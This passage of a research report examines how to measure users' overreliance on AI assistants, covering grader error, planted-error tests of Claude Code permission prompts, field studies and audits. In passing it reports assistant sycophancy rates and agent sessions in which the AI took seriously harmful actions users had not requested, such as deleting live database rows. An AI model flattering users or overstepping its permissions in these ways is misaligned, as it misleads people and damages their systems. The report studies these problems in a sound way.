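The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of the truth in every case except the severe ones. Only one person labelled the conversations, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The 50 conversations were all in English, came from users who had sent feedback, and included extra severe cases. This sample is reasonable for testing whether the grader recognizes severe cases, but it can't show how often the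 grader raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. The assistant and the grader were also both Claude, so the grader would probably miss a false claim by the assistant if it made the same mistake.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The scale for reliance and dependency comes closest to measuring dependence. The rates below are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

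| Level | What the user says or does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the assistant as one tool among many and manages normally without it | nearly all |
| Mild | Checks with it by habit and feels uneasy without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Has difficulty coping without it, is distressed when it is unavailable, and takes many problems to it | 1 in 450–500 |
| Severe | Cannot function without it, and often has no other support | 1 in 2,500 |

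The grader mainly assesses what happens when the AI is unavailable. Long conversations, frequent use and a wide range of subjects don't count as evidence of overreliance. A mild example is a user who checks every important email with the assistant and spent a day worrying after sending one without it. A severe case is a user who can't choose lunch without asking the assistant.

The scale therefore avoids mistaking heavy use for dependence, but it relies on users to describe their lives. The grader sees one conversation at a time, so a person who copes badly without the assistant but never says so gets a rating of "none". Even when users say they need the assistant, the evidence isn't conclusive, since some of them may have been unable to cope before they started using it. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, other sources of support were absent, estranged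 or rejected. The assistant may have displaced those sources, or users may have turned to it because they already lacked support.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate cases were much more common, especially for actions, where they appeared in about 1 in 113 conversations. In the typical action case, the user asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete script, and appeared to use it unchanged.

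The rates also depended heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% on healthcare or on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. An average over all traffic greatly understates how common the pattern is in conversations where people ask for personal advice.

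The low rate for software does not show that overreliance is rare among programmers. The instructions for grading distorted beliefs exclude incorrect code and wrong calculations, and the screen discards purely technical work. A programmer who accepted a serious bug without reading the code would therefore not appear in these figures.

Conversations with higher ratings for dependence, attachment or vulnerability also had more potential for distortion and more signs of harm. The researchers expected this. But the same model made all of these judgments from the same text, so a dramatic conversation may have received high ratings on several scales because of its tone.

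### From potential harm to actual harm

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare using an assistant to visiting a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could therefore mislead the patient, but most patients come to no harm. Similarly, a user who asks for help with a breakup message may get one that expresses exactly what they wanted to say. The grader can detect that the user let the assistant choose the wording, but it seldom has information about what the user values.

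Support and distortion can also be hard to tell apart. In a separate test of the assistant's replies, an invented user who was overwhelmed by chores asked the AI to decide what they should do. Two replies gave the same core advice: eat something, then return to work. A grader classed the reply that gave orders as disempowering, but not the one that added "you know your body." The researchers found that such phrases alone sometimes led this grader to classify identical advice differently. A developer who used these grades as a target could improve them by adding a polite sentence to each answer.

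The study's evidence of actual harm came from what users reported later in the same conversation. Some said they regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The quotations in the study are illustrations written by the model, not users' exact words.) Others described acting on a false belief, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

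About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief. That is about a tenth of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs of a regretted or inauthentic action, or 2% of the 13,172 with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. In the main sample, the grader found no case in which a user had taken on value judgments that were not their own.

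Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and people who still believe a falsehood have nothing to regret. Both points are sound, but the figures are a lower limit only if the grader rarely flagged regret by mistake. The researchers checked this part of the grading on just a handful of real examples. If the grader had wrongly flagged regret in 2% of the conversations it examined for distorted actions, those errors alone would account for all 270 cases.

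Grading the assistant's behaviour is easier, because the transcript contains everything it wrote. For a later study, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. It then used a classifier to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates measure how often users received flattering answers, but not how many users believed them.

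### What users' ratings add

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of users' ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions, and this pattern held across subjects.

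Users therefore seem to like these conversations, at least at the time, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on user approval. But the comparison can't show that they liked the distortion itself. They may have valued a quick, confident answer, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful one.

Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having taken an action that wasn't their own. This is partly true by definition, because the grader counted regret as one of these signs, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Approval is therefore a poor substitute for ground truth, because it doesn't reflect errors that users haven't noticed.

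The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers used the same grader for every month, so a change of grader can't explain the rise. It could come from a change in who sends feedback, or from users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

Better models could also have raised the rate without any change in the number of worrying conversations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged and 300 are complaints about failures such as broken code. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the total falls to 800 and the same 50 flagged conversations raise the rate from 5% to 6.25%.

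A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also increased within the high-risk subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months rather than all at once. Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and their data do not favour one explanation over another.

### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

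The studies of disempowerment look for signs of trouble, but conversations can also show users taking care, such as by questioning an answer or checking a fact. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from a list of 24 behaviours that make for safe and effective use of AI, of which only 11 are visible in a chat. The other 13, which include being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen elsewhere.

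Claude Sonnet 4 checked 9,830 conversations from one week of January 2026, each with several exchanges, for each of the 11 behaviours. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. This doesn't show that refining an answer makes people more critical, because conversations with more turns also give users more opportunities to do either.

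The more relevant result concerns "artifacts", which are finished products such as documents, programs and interactive tools. They appeared in 12.3% of the conversations. Users who received one gave more instructions but did less visible checking:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
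| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, given that the sample has 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others. Anthropic offers three other possible explanations. Polished work may look finished, so users see no need to question it. The tasks may differ, since factual precision matters less in the layout of an app than in a legal analysis. Or users may check the work outside the chat by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

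Only the first of these explanations would amount to overreliance, and the conversations aren't enough to distinguish it from the others. Checking outside the chat is an especially plausible explanation for programs. People who run a program will probably return to complain if it fails but have nothing to report if it works, so the successful tests don't appear in the chat. Documents have no such simple test, so it would be useful to report fact-checking rates for documents and programs separately. If fact-checking falls just as much for documents, running the code can't fully explain the drop.

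The grading is also less certain than in the disempowerment study. Anthropic found similar results across days of the week and six languages, and reviewed 200 discarded chats by hand, but it reported no comparison between the 11 classifiers and human labels. Stable results don't show that the classifiers are accurate, because a classifier that misses the same polite forms of doubt every day would also produce stable results.

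### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known estimate of emotional reliance in a deployed product. It estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom would be 1.2 million people.

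OpenAI defines the concerning pattern as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to the usual meaning of emotional reliance, but the published rate covers "potential" signs of it. OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. We also can't tell from them whether ChatGPT caused the attachment. Testing that requires experiments, such as the trial OpenAI ran with MIT.

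OpenAI's figure is hard to compare with the Claude results, which found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, or 0.08%. OpenAI counts users and messages instead of conversations, and the two companies define attachment differently. A person who has ten conversations a week also has ten chances to be counted as a user with signs of attachment, so the rate per user can be higher than the rate per conversation.

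The same document gives several figures about the model's replies, but they don't show how common emotional reliance is among users. Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether replies were desirable. On a test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% after an update to the model.

OpenAI keeps this distinction in its later system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests of new models. The card for GPT-5.1 separates measurements of live traffic from tests on near-worst-case conversations. In the 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard test cases do not represent average traffic. Scores from either card's tests cannot replace the 2025 estimate of how many users are affected.

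*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on an internal OpenAI document. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Asking for advice is not in itself a sign of emotional reliance, so the 15% doesn't update the earlier 0.15% figure.

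### Why rare problems are hard to count

False alarms outnumbered real cases in the earlier example of wholesale delegation, and they also inflate the count of a rare behaviour. The size of this error depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the true share of conversations with the behaviour. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of other conversations that the grader correctly leaves unflagged.

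Suppose that 0.05% of conversations show severe dependence, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations:

| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | about 1,000 | about 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 998,500 | about 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The apparent rate is about 0.145%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags are correct. The grader wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary conversations, but there are nearly 2,000 of these for every real case.

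The general relation is

apparent rate = (prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Solving it for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.05%. The correction works well if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. If it doesn't, tiny changes in the assumed value transform the answer. Here the apparent rate stays at 0.145% and the sensitivity at 90%:

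| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.161% | 100% |
| 99.95% | 0.106% | 66% |
| 99.90% | 0.050% | 31% |
| 99.86% | 0.006% | 3% |
| 99.80% | below zero | impossible |

A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed specificity can make the difference between finding a real problem and finding almost none. The negative result in the last row means that the assumed specificity must be too low, because it implies more false alarms than the grader's total number of flags. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would raise the corrected prevalence only from 0.050% to 0.064%.

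The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the Claude results. The whole process rated 1 in 2,500 conversations (0.04%) as showing severe dependence, so its specificity for that rating must have been at least 99.96%. This is attainable because the screen removed almost 93% of conversations before Opus could misjudge them. But if the specificity was 99.98%, about half of the severe flags were wrong. A test on 50 conversations is too small to distinguish 99.98% from 99.999%, since even a perfect score on 50 ordinary conversations would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

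The grader probably also confused neighbouring levels of dependence in some cases. Moderate dependence was about five times as common as severe dependence, so if the grader had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up about half of the severe total.

Sharma and colleagues found one clear group of false alarms in their own results. Their scale for treating the AI as an authority is meant to exclude users who place themselves above it, for example by making it call them "Master". But these users formed the second-largest group among the 539 conversations they analysed for this trait. The scale had been among the most accurate in validation, so a good score on a small sample did not prevent a systematic mistake in real traffic.

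False alarms matter even more when a company counts users instead of messages. Suppose that a grader wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and that the company counts a user as affected after a single flag. If each user sends 15 messages a week and the errors are independent, the grader will flag about 0.15% of users each week even if none of them is emotionally reliant. That equals OpenAI's published rate, although OpenAI has not said that it counts users this way. OpenAI does acknowledge that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

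False alarms also distort trends. In the example above, if true prevalence doubled from 0.05% to 0.10%, the apparent rate would rise by only about a third, from 0.145% to 0.190%. If prevalence stayed the same but specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the apparent rate would rise to about 0.245%. A new model's warmer style or new slang among users could lower specificity enough to raise the apparent rate more than a real doubling of dependence would.

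Measuring specificity directly takes a lot of labeling. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 96,000 ordinary conversations. Labeling a random sample of the flagged conversations takes far less work. If people read 300 of the 1,450 flagged conversations and judged that 31% were flagged correctly, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Real cases that the grader caught would then make up between about 0.037% and 0.053% of all conversations, a much narrower range than the table above allows.

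Such an audit leaves out the cases the grader missed, which in this example are 50 among almost a million conversations. Reviewers could look for them among the conversations that came closest to being flagged. Both checks require someone to read private conversations about distress and dependence, which Anthropic designed its analysis tool, Clio, to avoid.

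## Do users catch the assistant's mistakes in real work?

Product records and conversations seldom show whether the assistant was wrong, so researchers can't calculate from them what share of its mistakes users catch. Researchers can instead plant errors, study errors caused by a malfunction, or have experts audit a sample of outputs after users have acted on them.

Known errors give the most direct measure of automation bias because they fill in the "output wrong" column of the two-by-two table. Researchers also need to know how often users reject correct output, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. They need a comparison group without the assistant too, since some users would have made the same mistake alone.

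An experiment with management consultants shows why it matters to have a control group working without AI. According to Mollick, one of the researchers, the Boston Consulting Group designed a task that the AI could not solve, with a tricky statistical issue and some misleading data. Consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it. So 30–40% of the answers given with AI were wrong, but about 16% would have been wrong anyway, which means that the AI accounts for roughly half of the mistakes. Without the control group, all of them might have been mistaken for automation bias.

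### Planted errors

Before Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, it tested whether people would catch a dangerous command in one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

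Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between 12% and 16%. It was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the theory that people stop reading prompts after a long run of harmless ones. But Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it appeared after a set time, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts by then may have been approving everything quickly from the start. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign the command's position for each tester in advance, and compare only testers who worked long enough to reach the late positions.

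The automated check judged the same 1,053 commands and blocked 89% of them. The published totals allow a full comparison:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but just 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, so human review added little where it would have been most useful.

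The 13.6% figure is precise for these testers, but it could be too low or too high for ordinary users. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Under the checking rule, an error that wouldn't harm them wasn't worth checking for, so approving prompts unread was a sensible way to finish a paid task. Some may also have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage.

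On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are subtle. Real users may also see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day for months, so the habit of approving them has far longer to form. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured the automated check. The vendor recorded the decisions, but Anthropic set the terms of the comparison and published it. Its article leaves out how often testers rejected harmless prompts and how often the automated check blocked harmless commands. Both figures affect what the result means. If testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts, in line with the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, they were more than four times as likely to reject the dangerous one, so some of them were reading the prompts. If they rejected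 13% of harmless prompts, there would be no sign that they could tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

The catch rate is so low that the practical conclusion would hold even if the estimate were quite inaccurate. If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 60% of such commands.

### Malfunctions

When a tool malfunctions in real work, people respond to its wrong output without knowing that anyone will measure their response. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied one such malfunction at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about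 the family. If the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flags the report, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The tool is far simpler than a conversational assistant, because it gives one number without an explanation and workers can't ask it questions.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families. The researchers could then calculate the score the tool should have displayed and compare it with the one workers saw. They analysed 11,802 reports up to December 2017 in which workers had been free to decide.

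Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The county accepted more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among reports that should have carried a flag, workers investigated about the same share regardless of the score displayed.

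The workers may not have noticed any errors, even though this looks like a high catch rate. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct facts, so someone who ignored the score would also have investigated the riskier families more often.

The workers generally used the score but often departed from it when it was too low. The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), reanalysed the data in a later paper with the same title. Before they had the tool, workers investigated 65% of the reports that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards 77%. For other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

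The malfunction did not affect cases at random, however. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the case data which scores were wrong, so the affected families may have differed from families with the same correct score. They conclude that the design can show that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but decisions alone cannot prove automation bias, because a worker who agreed with a wrong score may have had other reasons for agreeing.

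Workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports and 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that they recognized some of the mistakes. But they also seem to have investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services, which suggests that the flags influenced them. The researchers treat the evidence of this influence as only a hint. The 2022 analysis included only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Workers may also have gone along with some flags to avoid asking a supervisor rather than because they believed them.

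De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original information and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often have neither advantage. It is also unclear whether an explanation would have helped the workers. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the zeros, or it might have led them to think they didn't need to open the records.

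A company could apply the same method to an assistant. If a faulty update made a chatbot miscalculate dates for a week, its developer could find the affected answers, compute the right dates, and count how many users corrected the wrong ones. The developer would need to have kept the conversations and be willing to discuss the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common but organizations seldom disclose them.

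### Real settings with checkable answers

In some kinds of work, researchers can check the final answer, so they don't need to plant an error or wait for one. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues let students use ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in science, mathematics, economics and public health courses at a US university in the fall of 2023. The chatbot replaced the students' usual peer tutors for the first 30 minutes of a weekly study session. The researchers collected 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem, from 182 students, and teaching assistants graded the final answers.

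Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether ChatGPT had been right and whether the student had followed it. The published categories add up to this table:

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student followed it | 133 | 30 | 163 |
| Student did not follow it | 126 | 26 | 152 |
| Total | 259 | 56 | 315 |

Students caught 26 of the 56 wrong answers, or 46%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 59%. They followed 54% of the wrong answers and 51% of the right ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. Some of the right answers did not address the student's question, often because the student had not supplied the problem. Excluding those, students followed 62% of the right answers, but the difference from the 54% for wrong answers could still be due to chance.

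ChatGPT gave the students right and relevant answers 212 times, and in 46 of those conversations (22%) they ignored the good advice and got the problem wrong. It gave wrong answers 56 times, and in 13 of those (23%) they followed the answer and got the problem wrong. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the counts of 46 and 13 that the students did not overrely on the AI, but the rates are almost equal, and the counts differ because students had many more chances to ignore good advice.

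GPT-4o's labels may also be unreliable. Students who followed a wrong answer solved the problem 57% of the time, compared with 35% for students who ignored one, even though following bad advice should not help. With numbers this small, the gap may be due to chance. Other possible explanations are that ChatGPT's errors often didn't affect the solution, or that GPT-4o mislabeled right answers as wrong. GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, but that test covered only about 25 conversations.

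One published example shows how hard it is to define "following" advice in a conversation. A student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and the assistant correctly gave it as heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert from Celsius to kelvin. The paper classifies the student as having followed the advice, but describes the student as not following it in the explanation printed beside that category. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the student used the formula but applied it incorrectly.

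The setting was more natural than a laboratory, but the 46% may not hold for students today. Many of these students had little experience with ChatGPT, and they were used to human tutors. The model was also wrong in 18% of conversations, far more often than current models would be on similar problems, and students who rarely see errors may check less.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI affects the way people check its work. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their normal hourly rates, with a bonus for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose candidates based on mathematical ability. The recruiters believed the candidates were real applicants, but he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each person's ability.

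Chance decided whether a recruiter worked alone, with an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or with one that was almost always right. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, 8 of them with the AI, and then reviewed 32 without feedback. The approximate results for those 32 are:

| AI's accuracy | Recruiter followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
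|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent about a third less time on each application and followed its advice much more often. Dell'Acqua concludes that an AI that is too good can make people inattentive and worsen the decisions they make with it.

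The evidence for the change in effort is stronger than the evidence for worse decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which also scored recruiters' confidence in each decision, recruiters with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate. He also notes that the praise for the two AIs in the instructions was worded slightly differently, and that this wording may have affected recruiters more than the stated accuracy did.

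Collins reads the table differently. The recruiters were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the AI that was 85% accurate. They overrode it on the wrong occasions, as participants did in the used-car experiment, but did not follow it too often overall.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, because each decision was a simple yes or no. Correct decisions consist of good advice that recruiters followed and bad advice that they rejected. Followed advice consists of good advice that they followed and bad advice that they followed. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives

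correct decisions − advice followed = errors caught − errors followed

with each term as a share of all decisions. For the 85% AI, the left side is about 0.5 percentage points. The AI's errors made up 15% of decisions, so recruiters caught about 7.75% and followed about 7.25%, a catch rate of 52%. For the 75% AI, the left side is about 22 points and errors made up 25% of decisions, which gives a catch rate of 95%.

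The second figure is hard to believe because recruiters without AI made the right choice only 72% of the time. The AI's accuracy on these applications may have differed from the stated 75%, or the study may have counted "following" differently. The extra ten seconds per application suggest that recruiters checked the weaker AI more closely, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Audits of real output

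In an audit, reviewers take a random sample of real outputs, decide which were wrong, and check whether users rejected or corrected them. This requires no deception and uses errors the assistant makes in practice, but the main difficulty is finding enough of them.

Suppose an audit finds 10 errors and users accepted 5. The best estimate of the catch rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 76%. The company could not tell whether its users catch a quarter of errors or three-quarters. The width of the interval depends on the number of errors, and not on how many outputs the reviewers read:

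| Errors found | 95% interval if users caught half | Outputs to audit if 2% are wrong | Outputs to audit if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 37–63% | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 40–60% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 45–55% | 20,000 | 400,000 |

Reviewers can find errors faster by checking work that is likely to contain them, such as code that later failed its tests. But a failed test also alerts the user, so users may catch these errors more often than others.

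Reviewers miss errors too, which can make users look more careful than they are. Suppose users corrected 40 of 100 wrong outputs. Reviewers find all 40 because the corrections draw their attention, but they find only half of the other 60. They would calculate a catch rate of 40 out of 70, or 57%, when the true rate is 40%. Reviewers should therefore judge each output before they see what the user did with it.

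In a related study, Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

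These users had their own work at stake, so the result partly answers the objection that the paid testers had nothing to lose. But the review counted only the harmful actions that went ahead, not those that users refused, so it gives no catch rate. The users also chose their own settings, and people who work on riskier systems may prefer manual approval. And if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions among those with the automated check, that alone would lower the share of flagged sessions with serious harm in that group.

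### Incident reports and court filings

Public reports of failures are easier to collect than audits. Ibrahim and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. Three language models labelled each of 1,339 incidents based on its title and description, and the researchers counted an incident only if all three models agreed that it fit. This produced 147 cases, or 11%. When one researcher labelled 100 incidents by hand, about 30% of the models' positive labels in that sample were wrong.

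Even with better labels, the 11% would not be a rate of overreliance, because it is a share of reported incidents and also changes with the number of reports about deepfakes, privacy or anything else. Calculating a rate would require the number of wrong outputs that people received, which nobody knows. The database also leaves out successful checks, because a doctor who spots a wrong AI diagnosis and ignores it has no incident to report.

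Counts of court filings with invented citations have the same problem, although a citation is much easier to check than most AI output. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2023, in which lawyers submitted a brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A growing number of such filings might mean that lawyers have become less careful. But more lawyers may be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers may be checking more citations. In this invented example, reported cases almost double while lawyers become more careful and the assistant more accurate:

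| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 500 (5%) | 1,200 (2%) |
| Share that lawyers catch | 80% | 90% |
| Filings that reach the court with an invented citation | 100 | 120 |
| Share that someone notices and reports | 50% | 80% |
| Reported cases | 50 | 96 |

A researcher could estimate how often invented citations reach the courts, including those nobody has noticed, by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. Calculating the catch rate would also require the citations that lawyers removed, which are in drafts that law firms have strong reasons to keep confidential. Incident reports are still useful for learning how failures happen and deciding which errors to test.

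### The ethics of planting errors in a live product

Planting an error in real work can cause the harm the study is meant to measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to randomly assign wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline, so the accidental malfunction was especially valuable to them.

The danger is much smaller when the researchers control what happens after the decision. Anthropic could change the text of a prompt without changing the command behind it, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters could not deprive anyone of a job, because the people in the files had not applied for one. A chatbot company has no such control over false medical advice, because the user may close the window and act on the advice before anyone can correct it.

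Even a harmless test deceives people. A programmer who approves a fake command to delete a database may panic, and may later wonder which of the product's other messages are false. A company can reduce the deception by telling users in advance that a few prompts will be tests and asking for their consent. The notice may make users more careful, which would raise the measured catch rate. But each user needs to see only one test. If 1,000 users see one planted error each, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, so the tests can be rare enough that users have little reason to change their habits.

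A product with an automated check could avoid false prompts. When the check identifies a dangerous command that the agent has actually proposed, the product could display the usual prompt, record the user's decision, and then block the command either way and explain why. This would measure how users respond to real errors in their own work, at the rate those errors occur. It would leave out the dangerous commands that the check fails to recognize, which were 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. The company would also have to be certain that the block works every time.

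No product can block the consequences of wrong advice about health, law or relationships, so it is safer to plant such errors only in studies with volunteers and to correct every error before the volunteers leave. Those volunteers know they are in a study, so they may catch more mistakes than they would at home.

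## What happens when the assistant is taken away?

A withdrawal study is the most direct way to look for dependence because it measures how people manage without the assistant, whereas tests with known errors measure how well people check it while they have it. An outage, a legal ban or a researcher's instructions can take the assistant away. If people then do worse, it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to dependence.

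### Why a drop in performance is not enough

Suppose that workers produce 100 units a week with an assistant and 70 after losing it, while similar people who never had the assistant produce 80. Of the 30-unit drop, 20 units are help that the workers no longer receive, and only the other 10 are dependence.

- lost help = output with the assistant − output of people who never had it
- dependence = output of people who never had it − output after withdrawal

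The same drop can have quite different meanings, depending on the comparison group:

| | Workers became dependent | No lasting effect | Workers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After withdrawal | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Never had it | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Lost help | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Dependence | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The workers' records are identical in all three columns, so we can only tell which column is true by comparing them with people who never had the assistant. Experiments can create such a group. In a Turkish school trial, students who had practised with a chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. Outside experiments, people who have never used an assistant are increasingly rare, and they may differ from users in other ways.

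Researchers often compare workers' output after the assistant is taken away with their output before they adopted it. This can understate the loss because people improve with experience. If workers produced 75 before adoption and would have reached 80 without the assistant, a fall to 70 would look like a loss of 5 when the real loss is 10.

Dependence also takes a larger study to detect than the total drop. For a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real effect,

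people needed per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation of output between workers is 40, a study needs about 28 people per group to detect the 30-point drop and 256 per group to detect the 10 points of dependence.

Dependence is a lasting state, so people's behavior soon after an assistant is taken away may not reflect it. In the first hours, they may look for a replacement or put off the tasks they used it for. Laboratory experiments on whether people give up sooner just after losing an assistant have the same limit, since they observe only the first few minutes.

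### Outages at a customer support company

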